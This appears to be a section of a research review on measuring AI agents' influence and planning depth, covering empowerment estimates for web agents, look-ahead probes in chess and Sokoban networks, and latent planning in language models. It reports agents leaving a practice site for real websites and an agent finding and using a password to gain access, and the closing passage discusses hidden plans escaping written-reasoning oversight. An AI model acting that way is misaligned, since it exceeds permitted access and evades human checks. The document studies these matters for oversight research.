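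Goal revelation is also flawed, because it can stay high when people cannot attain their goals. Suppose an interface lets a person attain either of two goals 90% of the time, and someone rewires it so that pursuing one goal delivers the other. An observer who knows about the rewiring can still infer what the person wanted, so revelation stays at 0.9 bits while the success rate falls to zero. Even in 1,000 random environments without useless switches or swapped goals, empowerment and revelation were highest in the same state only 57.8% of the time.

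Two of the paper's results matter for measuring goal scope. First, if a hundred goals lead to only two distinct behaviours, watching the behaviour can reveal at most 1 bit about the goal. Watching for longer doesn't help if two goals produce the same behaviour, as when one person works toward a goal set for 2080 and another does identical work for Friday's salary. Second, an agent that pursues one known goal by a fixed rule generates no directed information, even if it rebuilds a city, because nothing in its actions is left to chance. Researchers who want to measure influence from what an agent actually does therefore need to get it to behave in varied ways.

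### Estimating empowerment from transcripts

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) does this by giving an agent many different tasks. Its estimator, EELMA, measures "effective empowerment", the information that the agent's own actions carry about later states. EELMA doesn't search for the most influential behaviour available, so an agent that could do a lot but holds back gets a low score. It also replaces the fixed *n* with a discount factor γ. A state *k* steps ahead has weight (1−γ)γᵏ, so when γ is 0.9 the later state is nine steps ahead on average.

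The estimate takes five steps:

1. The researchers run the agent on many tasks in one environment and save the transcripts. EELMA never receives the goals or the scores.
2. They draw triples from the transcripts, each consisting of an observation, the action that followed and an observation from some way further on.
3. A pretrained text encoder turns each piece of text into a list of 32 numbers. Training brings the numbers for different descriptions of the same state close together.
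4. Small neural networks learn to pick the true later observation from a batch that also contains observations from other transcripts. They do this once using the current observation alone and once using the observation and the action.
5. The researchers subtract the score without the action from the score with it and average the differences. If the action doubles the probability of what came later, that case contributes 1 bit.

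Song and colleagues checked EELMA on text versions of two small puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi and moving around a grid with boxes, where they could calculate true empowerment by counting. The rank correlation between estimated and true empowerment was 0.80 to 0.94. As expected, an agent shut in by fixed boxes had very little empowerment, one with an open route had more, and one that could push the boxes had the most. Without a chain of thought, GPT-4o-mini's empowerment on the grid fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits.

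When the researchers reworded the observations, direct counting failed because it treated each new wording as a new state. EELMA still worked well on the grid, but in one Tower of Hanoi comparison its average estimate after rewording was 0.025 bits, when the true value was 0.295.

They then tested four models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B) on WebArena, a set of practice websites where agents carry out tasks such as finding the price range of a printer. On three of the four kinds of site (a code repository, a Reddit-style forum and a shop's administration pages), the rank correlation between empowerment and reward was 0.83 to 0.94. Over all 16 pairs of model and site it was only 0.39, though none of the simpler measures, such as the variety of pages visited, had a correlation above 0.16.

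The reward in these comparisons is discounted, so it favours speed. On the forum, o3 completed 17% of its tasks and GPT-4o completed 14%, but o3 took more steps and earned less reward. EELMA estimated o3's empowerment at 0.39 bits and GPT-4o's at 0.71 bits, so its ranking reflected how quickly the models got results, even though o3 completed slightly more tasks.

On the fourth site, the online shop, empowerment was unrelated to reward. The researchers suggest that the agents could already navigate the shop well enough and were limited by their reasoning about prices. In a separate test with customer-service tools for a retailer, the ranking was reversed. All three models passed only 3–7% of the tasks, but the smaller ones kept inventing invalid commands, and EELMA counted the resulting variety of error messages as influence.

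Qwen2.5-32B did poorly on the forum but had about as much empowerment as o3. In 40% of its attempts it left the practice site for outside websites, including the real Reddit, and the range of pages it saw there raised its empowerment score. The score wrongly predicted success. It is also a doubtful measure of reach, because loading a page changes what the agent observes but usually changes very little on the site itself. EELMA estimates empowerment from the agent's observations, so it does not distinguish visiting a page from changing it.

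The most promising result came from a version of the shop's administration pages where the agent had to log in with a password it had to find on another page. Nothing in the scoring rewarded this, but GPT-4o with one step of memory managed it in 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. True empowerment cannot be negative, so the negative value is an approximation error, but the gap is large. Most of the evidence comes from the passwords, because the difference for usernames alone was not statistically significant. Song and colleagues propose using such jumps in estimated empowerment to detect an agent that has gained more access than it should have, without listing every dangerous action in advance.

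### Choices that change the number

An analyst has to choose *n* before calculating *n*-step empowerment, and the choice can determine the result. With *n* = 1, an agent in a small room scores the same as one in an open field, as long as no wall is next to it. With *n* = 100, an agent in the 10×10 maze can reach any cell from any other, so every position scores 6.6 bits and the measure no longer distinguishes between positions. A movable box adds nothing to the score if the agent needs *n* + 1 steps to move it. No single value of *n* therefore shows how far an agent's influence extends, so analysts would have to calculate empowerment for many values and look at how it changes.

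The result also depends on which states the analyst treats as different. After ten moves on the open grid, an agent that senses only its position has 7.8 bits of empowerment. If it also remembers every action it took, each of the ten million sequences ends in a different state, and it has 23.2 bits, although nothing outside the agent has changed. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) deals with this by stating a resolution ε with every value, so that differences smaller than ε don't count. Two laboratories could then compare their results, but someone still has to decide which differences matter.

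Influence through other people is harder to measure. An agent might persuade an official to change a rule, which could matter more than a thousand edits to files, but the transcript may record only that the agent sent a message. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not capture indirect influence over what others believe and do. In principle, an analyst could include the official's later decisions among the outcomes, but would need to know how she would have responded to every message the agent might have sent. The official may also be trying to influence the agent, and *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the single-agent definition does not extend directly to several agents that interact.

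### Splitting outcomes by distance

A total in bits doesn't measure how far an agent's influence reaches. Someone in a locked room with a thousand working light switches has a capacity of up to 1,000 bits, given enough time. Someone with a single button that turns on a lamp on another continent has a capacity of 1 bit, but their influence reaches much further. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that an agent can do well on such measures while staying in a small area, if the area offers enough states to switch between.

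The definition can, however, be applied to space. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) defines capacity for any finite future variable, so an analyst can include only the conditions at a chosen distance. *Multi-Agent Empowerment* similarly uses a "sensor" to select which parts of the future state count. Neither work measures reach this way, but the calculation is simple in a small case.

A robot is in a long corridor with a lamp in every cell. At each step it can move one cell or flip the lamp beside it, and it has ten steps. To flip a lamp nine cells away, it needs nine moves and one flip. If it never breaks down, it has 1 bit of influence over each lamp up to nine cells away and none over lamps farther away. If it instead has a 10% chance of breaking down for good at each step, its influence is 0.76 bits over the lamp beside it, 0.40 bits over one four cells away and 0.21 bits over one nine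 cells away. These figures should not be added together, because the robot does not have time to flip all the lamps.

Plotting such figures against distance would show how an agent's influence fades with distance, and repeating this for successively later windows of observation would show how it fades over time. The analyst could report the distance at which influence drops below, say, a tenth of a bit. Like the blurred edge of Levin's cone, this boundary depends on the chosen cut-off, but anyone using the same cut-off and the same description of the outcomes could check it.

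The boundary would describe what the agent can affect, and an agent may want much less. A night watchman with the keys to a dam's control room could flood a valley, but he may only want to finish his shift. Evidence that an agent seeks more influence does not show how large its goals are either, because influence helps with many goals. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) describes simulations in which an agent whose only aim was empowerment rebuilt a world of blocks to suit its own body. The agent was trying only to have more options a few steps later, and its designers had chosen how many steps.

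An agent may also want more than it can affect, or not know what it can affect. *Active Inference* (2026) separates objective empowerment, the control an agent could have in principle, from subjective empowerment, the control it believes it has. An agent that has never noticed a switch cannot plan to use it, and one that wrongly believes it controls a distant lamp may waste effort trying to turn it on. Subjective empowerment is therefore the better guide to which distant goals an agent might adopt. It is harder to measure in a language model, because researchers cannot look up the model's beliefs about its own influence as explicit probabilities.

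Plasticity could measure how strongly an agent responds when a distant outcome becomes more or less likely. An experimenter would give the agent news about conditions at different distances and measure how many bits of that news carry into its actions. An agent with wide influence that responds only to nearby news would resemble the watchman.

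## Look-ahead inside game-playing neural networks

An agent that makes a far-sighted choice may have looked ahead, or it may have learned a habit that happens to help later. Behaviour alone rarely shows which, so some researchers examine the activity inside a neural network while it chooses. Games suit this work especially well because their rules define a step, which lets researchers count how many steps ahead a piece of information refers to. In many positions a computer can also work out the best sequence of moves for both sides, so researchers know what to look for inside the network.

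Reading a model's written plans is a poor substitute for examining its internal computation. In one example from *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), a language model trained on noughts and crosses wrote that taking a certain square would force a win, because its opponent would then have to block on another square. That other square was already occupied, and the model had also miscounted the pieces. Its move was still optimal, though only two squares were empty. The model probably did not find the move through this plan, since the plan depended on an impossible reply.

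### Probes and activation patching

Each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a piece of information from those numbers. To look for a future move, they record the activations in thousands of positions, label each position with the move that comes later in the best line of play, train the probe on some positions and test it on the rest. They keep the probe simple so that it cannot work out the answer by itself. As a check, they train the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights, which has learned nothing about the game.

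A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network, but the network may not use it.

Activation patching tests whether a network's choice of move depends on the information at a particular place in the network. Researchers run the network on a position and on a slightly altered version in which the original best move is no longer good. They then rerun the original position, replacing the activations at that place with those from the altered run. If the probability the network assigns to the original best move drops sharply, its choice depended on information at that place. Patching does not show what the information was, so researchers usually combine it with a probe.

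### The third half-move in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate program that searches possible continuations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search program and kept the network that proposes moves. The network receives one board position and gives every legal move a probability in a single pass, so any look-ahead has to happen inside it. A slightly smaller network playing this way has earned ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far higher than those of most amateurs.

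A half-move is one move by one player. Leela chooses half-move 1, the opponent replies with half-move 2, and Leela's next move is half-move 3. Jenner and colleagues describe half-move 3 as two turns ahead because it comes two half-moves after half-move 1.

"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tests whether the chess network Leela looks ahead. The paper starts with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move. It discards those that a smaller network could solve, those that Leela got wrong and those where the opponent's reply was hard to predict, which leaves 22,500. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its decision to move the knight.

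To make the altered positions, the researchers added, removed or moved one piece. They chose changes that made Leela stop choosing the best move but had little effect on the smaller network, so that the changes mostly could not be detected with simple rules of thumb. Leela has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could patch one square at a time.

Patching the square where the third half-move lands reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. Log odds are the natural logarithm of a probability divided by one minus that probability, so a fall of 1.88 takes a move from 50% to 13%. The altered square and the landing square of the first half-move also mattered, as expected. Among the other 61 squares, even the most influential one in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.

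The probe found the landing square of the third half-move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of Leela.

Jenner and colleagues also traced the information through Leela's 360 attention heads, the components that carry information between squares. One head often carried information from the landing square of the third half-move back to that of the first. Cutting this connection reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together. Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece. When the third half-move was a rook move, the researchers stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of its landing square, so that the network could not account for what a rook there would do. Across all piece types, this kind of cut reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer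 lines. Cutting the heads for other pieces had little effect, which makes this the best evidence that Leela works out the consequences of a future move.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to lines of five and seven half-moves. Patching the landing square of the fifth half-move changed Leela's first choice in most types of puzzle. The effect was strong when the opponent's fourth half-move captured the piece Leela would just have moved, and barely visible when Leela's fifth captured the piece the opponent had just moved. For the seventh half-move, patching had a small effect, and the probe did only slightly better on Leela than on a random network. Cruz concludes that the seventh half-move, six after the one Leela is choosing, is near the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

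Probes could read the opponent's moves (the second and fourth half-moves) with high accuracy, but patching their landing squares had no significant direct effect. Leela may use this information in a way that patching one square at a time misses, or it may not need it.

Jenner and colleagues had followed only one line per puzzle. To find out whether Leela considers several lines, Cruz selected 609 puzzles where it had no clear preference between two first moves. Patching the landing square of the third half-move in one line often made Leela more likely to play the first move of the other. This is expected if the prospects of each line affect the choice between them. The effects were modest, and each reported puzzle type had between 36 and 111 examples. Cruz acknowledges that the methods cannot show whether Leela is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

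### Look-ahead that the final choice overrides

Leela can also find the winning move and then play something else. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) converted the activations after each of Leela's 15 layers into move probabilities, as if the network had stopped there. In many puzzles, the correct move was the most probable one after a middle layer but not after the last. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved.

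Look-ahead still worked in the forgotten puzzles. A probe found the third half-move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, and patching that move's landing square still had an unusually large effect. But 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead. The researchers found that its late layers increasingly favour safe positions. When they adjusted a late layer's activations to reduce the weight on the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

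Some of that gain may come from a general push towards aggression, which chess puzzles tend to reward. On a broader set of puzzles, Leela with the same adjustment also solved 34% of those where no layer had found the answer. Still, the probe and patching results show that Leela can look further ahead than its moves reveal.

### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a warehouse. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game from rewards alone, with no built-in simulator to plan with. Its network carries memory from one step to the next.

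Researchers trained probes to predict, for every square, whether a box would later leave it and in which direction, and whether the agent would step onto it and from where. When drawn on the board, the predictions formed arrows linking boxes to targets. The arrows grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and in some levels the network replaced a blocked route with a longer one. The predictions became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before it started.

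To test whether the agent used these plans, the researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. They then used the patterns the probes had learned to edit the network's memory directly, marking the short route as one the agent would never take and adding an arrow at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer edited, the agent solved the level by the long route in 90–99% of attempts when the edit concerned its own path, and in 56–81% when it concerned a box's path. Edits based on untrained probes worked 4–34% of the time. Part of each edit changed squares the agent had not yet reached, which is good evidence that information about later moves affects the current move.

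*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke et al., 2024) tested a similar agent on difficult standard levels. A probe predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. Edits to a box's direction worked 49.3% of the time, or 82.5% if the box could go in any new direction that did not get it stuck. Edits to the agent's own direction worked only 7.1% of the time, although the probe predicted that direction fairly well. A later study by the same group, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025), suggests that these edits usually failed because the activity that represents the agent's path matters only when the agent is not pushing a box.

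The 2025 study also found that the network stores its plan in 59 of the 96 channels in its hidden state, which represent future paths. Erasing the information these channels carried over from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The network's weights extend each path one square at a time. At an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along the path and erases its last few squares, which leaves room for another route. Strengthening the weights that extend paths let an agent trained on 10×10 boards solve a 40×40 level. The researchers found similar mechanisms in four other networks.

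Researchers disagree about whether this look-ahead counts as search, which Taufeeque and colleagues define as generating several plans, predicting how well each would turn out and picking the best. Bush and colleagues saw signs that their agent evaluates its plans. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a stored estimate of each plan's value and did not find one, though they had low confidence that none exists. In the mechanism they described a year later, stronger path segments suppress conflicting ones, so the network could drop bad routes without scoring a complete plan.

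The agent's plan also depends on how much time it has. At the start of a level, it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, and its plan improves faster during these circles than at other times. Forcing it to wait six steps first removed about 75% of the early circles. Its look-ahead depth would therefore be smaller if measured at the first step than a few steps later.

### What a depth figure measures

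The depth figure for Leela measures planning depth in the strict sense. It is the furthest half-move for which changing the network's information about that move still measurably alters its present choice. The 50 steps in Sokoban instead measure how far ahead a probe can predict. The edits on the difficult levels changed a box's direction on its current square, so they don't show that the plan for step 50 affects step 1.

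Steps in Sokoban and half-moves in chess are also different units. Pushing a box down a corridor can take ten steps but only one decision, while each half-move in chess gives a player a new choice. The figures therefore cannot show that the Sokoban agent looks further ahead than Leela, or that Leela looks further ahead than the human players in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026), which estimates their depth at 4 to 6 half-moves in another board game.

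The choice of puzzles biases Leela's figure upwards as an estimate of how far it usually looks ahead. Jenner and colleagues kept only the 2.5% of their puzzles that Leela solved and that seemed most likely to need look-ahead. In 83% of these, compared with 47% before filtering, the first two half-moves landed on the same square, usually because the opponent captured a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest. For the test of alternative moves, Cruz kept about one puzzle in 6,700. In an ordinary position, Leela may rely on rules of thumb and look ahead much less.

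The figure could underestimate how far ahead Leela can look. Patching one square at a time misses information spread over several squares, and Cruz did not test lines longer than seven half-moves. When Leela fails a puzzle, researchers usually don't know which line it was following, so they cannot measure how far ahead it looked.

Planning depth also differs from goal scope. A chess game can last more than eighty half-moves, and Leela's training favours moves that lead to a win at the end. A network can choose such moves by recognising which positions tend to win, without working out the moves between now and the end of the game.

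These methods are hard to apply outside games. When an agent organises a conference, a step could be a word, an email or a month of preparation. Nobody can list the best sequence of steps in advance, so researchers have no labels for training a probe. They would also struggle to make a small change that spoils only one future step. Rhymed verse is one of the few open-ended tasks that resemble a game in this respect, because the rhyme limits which words can end the line.

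## Planning ahead inside language models

Basic training scores a language model only on predicting the next token. It also has the model continue from the original text even after a bad prediction, so the model never has to finish a sentence that it started badly. *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann et al., 2026) argues that this biases models towards a narrow future horizon. Yet models can write a couplet whose second line makes sense and ends in a rhyme. A model might do this by picking the rhyming word early and writing towards it, or by writing most of the line before looking for a word that rhymes.

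A language model's design allows it to compute only what helps with the next token or to prepare for later tokens too. At each token the network computes activations, which it can use again when it produces later tokens. Training can therefore favour activations that help with a later token but not with the next one.

### Two conditions for latent planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set two conditions for latent planning in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. First, the model must internally represent a later word or idea, and this representation must cause it to write that word or express that idea. They call this forward planning. Second, the same representation must shape the text that leads up to that word or idea, which they call backward planning.

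They illustrate the difference with the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. That would meet the first condition. But the word "is" would probably come next whatever the capital was called, so the representation is unlikely to have influenced that word, and the second condition fails.

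Planning depth depends on the second condition. If a model stores a word for later and that word doesn't affect the steps in between, the model has prepared something, but its current step would have been the same without the word.

The two conditions also rule out evidence from probes alone. If a model only ever wrote 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict many of its future tokens even though the model would not need to plan.

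### The rhyme study of Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025 a team at Anthropic looked for both kinds of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models. They gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The team had trained a second network to break Haiku's activations into features, patterns of activity that each tend to appear with one idea. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line.

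When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The words before the last one changed too, because "like a starving" no longer suited the ending. The researchers also traced the word "like" back to the "rabbit" features, which strengthened other features that usually come before a comparison.

In a random sample of 25 poems, they then added the features for a word Haiku had not chosen, "rabbit" or "green", at the line break. Haiku ended the next line with the added word 70% of the time. After a first line about moonlight, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". They also tried intervening at different tokens in the carrot couplet, and only the intervention at the line break had any effect. Haiku therefore met both conditions, with a planning depth of about one line of verse.

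In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) object that this evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from a single model. Haiku is proprietary, so nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment. Later studies have used open models, whose networks anyone can examine.

### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen studied Qwen-3, a family of open models, in five sizes from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts during training). In one task, the models continued sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The answer is "an accountant", so a model has to pick the noun before it can choose "an" over the more common "a".

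All five models chose "a" correctly more than 80% of the time, but only the 14B model did the same for "an". The two smallest always wrote "a", and the 4B and 8B models came in between. In a similar task with "is" and "are", the smaller models could calculate the right number but did not match the verb to it, writing phrases such as "there are 1 dog".

In the 14B model, features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article "a" or "an". Switching such features off made "an" less likely. When a model had failed, making them five times stronger made "an" much more likely, even in the 4B and 8B models. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", which the models tended to write anyway.

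One objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as a single long word, which would require no planning. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the models also planned the verb in "there is 1 dog left", where this explanation is much less plausible. Their results are good evidence of latent planning, but only one token ahead, because the noun that influences the article comes immediately after it.

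### Rhymes in open models

To look for longer plans, Hanna and Ameisen had the Qwen-3 models complete 985 couplets on 43 topics. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time. Its internal activity suggested that it began the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that signal an approaching line ending became active and caused the model to retrieve the sound from the end of the first line and choose a word to match.

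The researchers then steered the models toward a different rhyme by weakening the features for the original rhyme sound at the end of the first line and strengthening those for the sound of another couplet. The 14B model's second line ended in the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word of the second line and asked the steered model to fill it in. It produced the new rhyme equally often whether the rest of the line came from the steered run or the original one, so steering had done little to fit the earlier words to the new ending.

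Hanna and Ameisen did find some shorter plans. In a small minority of couplets, the 14B model had features for a specific word, such as "night", just before it wrote "in the night". They think these plans cover short phrases but not whole lines.

Maar and colleagues reached a different conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over lines ending in a target sound, subtracted the average for lines ending in another sound, and added 1.5 times the difference at a single token near the end of a new first line. The models then rhymed with the target sound about as often as they normally rhymed with the correct one. Steering could also change the middle of the second line. After a line about a bird's wing, Gemma2 9B originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden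 light".

They tested backward planning by deleting the first line and the last word of the second line, then asking the model to complete what remained. Every model produced a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance. They concluded that latent planning is universal in language models and begins at or below 1 billion parameters.

Maar and colleagues' test for backward planning can detect a weaker influence than Hanna and Ameisen's. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it filled in the last word, so the steering could supply the new rhyme even if the earlier wording also helped. Maar and colleagues had the model fill in the last word without steering, so only the earlier wording could affect it. But beating chance is weak evidence of planning, and their chance level does not correct for topic. A first line that ends in "night" may lead to a second line about darkness,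 where "light" is a likely ending whether or not the model planned it.

Changing a model's activations at the line break gives better evidence of planning than changing them at the last word of the first line. That word already determines the rhyme, so changing the activations there may only make the model misread it, much as if someone had edited the prompt. The line break can only carry information about the rhyme if the model copied or computed it there before beginning the new line.

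Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two places in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. Probes at the line break could decode the coming rhyme in the largest model of each family, and this signal was generally stronger in larger models. Ma and Rui then patched activations between two versions of a couplet whose first lines ended in words such as "fright" and "fear".

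In Gemma-3-27B, copying the activations at the line break redirected 63% of the second lines to the other rhyme (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%), though this estimate comes from only five pairs of prompts. In the other 13 models, at most 7% of lines changed even when Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the line break in every layer, compared with 67% in Gemma-3-27B. These models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line, so the copy of it at the line break had almost no effect.

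Researchers traced the difference to five attention heads in Gemma-3-27B, which move information about the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Patching this information redirected 57% of lines. This is strong evidence of forward planning in one model. It does not show whether the model also plans backward, because the researchers counted how the lines ended and did not test whether earlier words had prepared for the ending.

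Ma and Rui also applied probes to 1,200 passages of ordinary text. The probes' accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead they did no better than a guess based on how common each token is. They predicted the rhyming word in the couplets far better, although it was also about eight tokens past the line break on average. So the largest models carry information about a specific token that far ahead when the task restricts what the token can be, but the probes did not detect this in ordinary text. A probe for exact tokens would miss a vaguer plan, however, such as the topic of the next paragraph.

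### Planning in code and path-finding

Computer code restricts later words too, because a program has to work. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, tested Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, on 60 short programming exercises that it could solve. They counted a case as planning only if suppressing the features for a later token changed the next token, changed at least one token between the two, and removed the later token from the output.

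In one exercise, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. Its solution needed the number 1, which is Python's index for the second element. Features for "1" were already active eight tokens earlier, when the model was about to write a comma. Suppressing them made the model close the bracket and end the function, and the program failed. This is a planning depth of eight tokens if the features represent the coming token. They may instead represent the request to sort by the second element. Suppressing them would then make the model lose track of the request, which would also change the program.

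Nainani and colleagues could classify 24 of the 60 exercises. Gemma planned in 13 and improvised in 11, with no clear rule for which it would do. The researchers also gave Gemma Anthropic's carrot couplet, which Haiku had completed by planning ahead. Gemma wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and it improvised the line, since features for "habit" mattered only at the last token.

Without instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests, the model solved all 11 exercises where the trained version had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 where the trained version had planned. In many of the others, the version without it still planned, but towards the wrong token. In an exercise on forming the largest number from a list of digits, for example, it planned to take the maximum when it should have sorted the list. Planning depth therefore does not show whether a plan is correct.

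Finding a route through a network of points takes more planning ahead than following grammar does. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on both tasks. They compressed each model's activations into a limited set of codes, then measured the mutual information between the codes from before the model started writing and the codes from each token it then wrote.

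For sentences that followed an artificial grammar, this information fell to about a fifth of its starting value within ten tokens. It did not fall steadily for routes, and on short routes the early activations contained more information about the second intermediate point than about the first. The researchers suggest that the models worked backwards from the destination, as a person might.

Each network also had two correct routes and a decoy. When a model wrote one correct route, its early activations held 6 to 8 times as much information about the other correct route as about the decoy, and 1.5 to 1.8 times as much on longer routes. This suggests that the models had computed more than one solution, although mutual information cannot show whether the unused route influenced the choice.

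*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, 2026) used route-finding problems to measure how many planning steps a model can carry out internally before it writes a token. Tiny models trained from scratch learned strategies of up to three steps. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five after extra training on the task, and GPT-5.4 reached seven after seeing a few examples in its prompt. No model learned a strategy deeper than five steps during training, but the five-step strategy then worked on problems of up to eight steps. Xu concludes that discovering a deep strategy is harder for models than carrying one out. These figures count steps along a route, all completed in a single pass through the network, so they cannot be compared with depths measured in tokens.

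### How early the answer appears

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model works out its answer before it writes a chain of thought. If it did, the written steps would not be needed to reach the answer, and a probe might find the answer at the start. Their method, Tele-Lens, trains a small network to read the activations at each token of the chain of thought and predict the final answer, the next eight tokens and the total length of the reasoning. They applied it to Qwen3-32B and to a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on the study's 12 tasks.

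Three of the tasks require many small steps. In one, the model has to decide whether a digit appears an even or an odd number of times in a sequence, so guessing is right half the time. In the smaller model, Tele-Lens gave the correct answer a probability of 0.49 to 0.51 as the model counted the fourth-, third- and second-last digits, and 0.97 after the last digit. Another task asks whether two points in a network are connected. There, Tele-Lens could read the answer only after the model had written out a complete path or loop. In both tasks, the answer became readable about one step before the reasoning ended.

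On questions about common sense or general knowledge, by contrast, Tele-Lens could often detect a hint of the answer within the first few tokens. But on almost all tasks, this early signal was less accurate than the answer the model gave without a chain of thought. The researchers interpret the signal as a rough impression based on familiar patterns. It can still be useful for deciding when to skip reasoning. When they let Qwen3-32B answer immediately if confidence in the early signal was high, the model skipped its reasoning on 16% of common-sense questions, and accuracy across all the tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

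The other predictions also reached only a short way ahead. In the smaller model, the correct token was among Tele-Lens's five best guesses more than half the time for the next two tokens, and accuracy generally declined after that. Tele-Lens predicted the length of the reasoning well in only two tasks, where that length depended on the length of the question.

### Why the findings disagree

Researchers disagree partly because they use different kinds of evidence. Finding a future word in a model's activations is weak evidence of planning, as Ma and Rui showed at the line break. Failing to find one is more informative, because a model cannot use information that its activations do not contain. The Tele-Lens result on counting is therefore fairly good but not conclusive evidence that those models did not compute the answer early, since they could have stored it in a form that the small network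 could not read.

The standard of proof also varies. Nainani and colleagues tested one couplet prompt in detail and counted something as a plan only if it changed the next token. A plan that only made certain words a little more likely would fail their test. Maar and colleagues could detect these small shifts because they averaged over a thousand couplets for each rhyme. A 2B model can therefore be classed as improvising under the first standard, even though a 1B model is classed as planning under the second.

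Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan one task at a time, starting with those that reduce their training errors most. Choosing between "a" and "an", for example, comes up constantly in English text, while couplets are rare. If they are right, a model has no single planning depth, and a depth measured on one task is weak evidence of the depth on another.

Model size only partly explains how well models plan ahead. Planning for "an" improved with size in the Qwen-3 models, and Gemma-3 models began to use the line break only at 27 billion parameters. But Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than twice as large, did not use it. Ma and Rui leave open whether the network's design or its training explains the difference.

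There is some evidence that training can make models look further ahead. Noci and colleagues trained models to run their internal state several steps forward before writing a token, and to check those steps against the text that followed. This raised accuracy on full-size Sudoku puzzles from 12.5% to 35.5%, but on mazes only from 18.5% to 21.5%. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tried a simpler change, training models to predict several tokens at once, and found no consistent benefit. Hanna and Ameisen expect more planning from reinforcement learning, where a model has to continue from its own earlier choices and a bad start can lose it the reward.

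### What a depth in tokens means for an agent

Depth in tokens measures how far ahead in its own text a model prepares, so it has no fixed relation to the time or distance the text is about. Eight tokens are about six English words, roughly enough for an agent to write "Book the main hall for next May", though the event is months away.

An agent can also write its plan into its context window and read each task when it needs it, so it does not have to hold the whole sequence in its activations. In the counting task, models did little better than chance without a chain of thought, but they could handle the whole sequence when they wrote out the count, even though the answer was not readable until the last digit. A short latent depth therefore does not clearly limit the length of the plan an agent can follow.

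If a model cannot coordinate more than a few steps internally, it has to write longer plans down, where people can check them. Xu draws this conclusion from the route-finding results, provided that similar limits hold more widely, and adds that developers could still explicitly teach a model deeper strategies. The limit applies to a single pass through the network, but an agent makes a new pass for every token. Gemma-3-27B's rhymes show that activations stored at one token can affect another about eight tokens later, so a hidden plan could in principle extend over many passes. The Tele-Lens results show no sign of this in the counting task, but the researchers were looking for the answers to set problems, not for a hidden aim.

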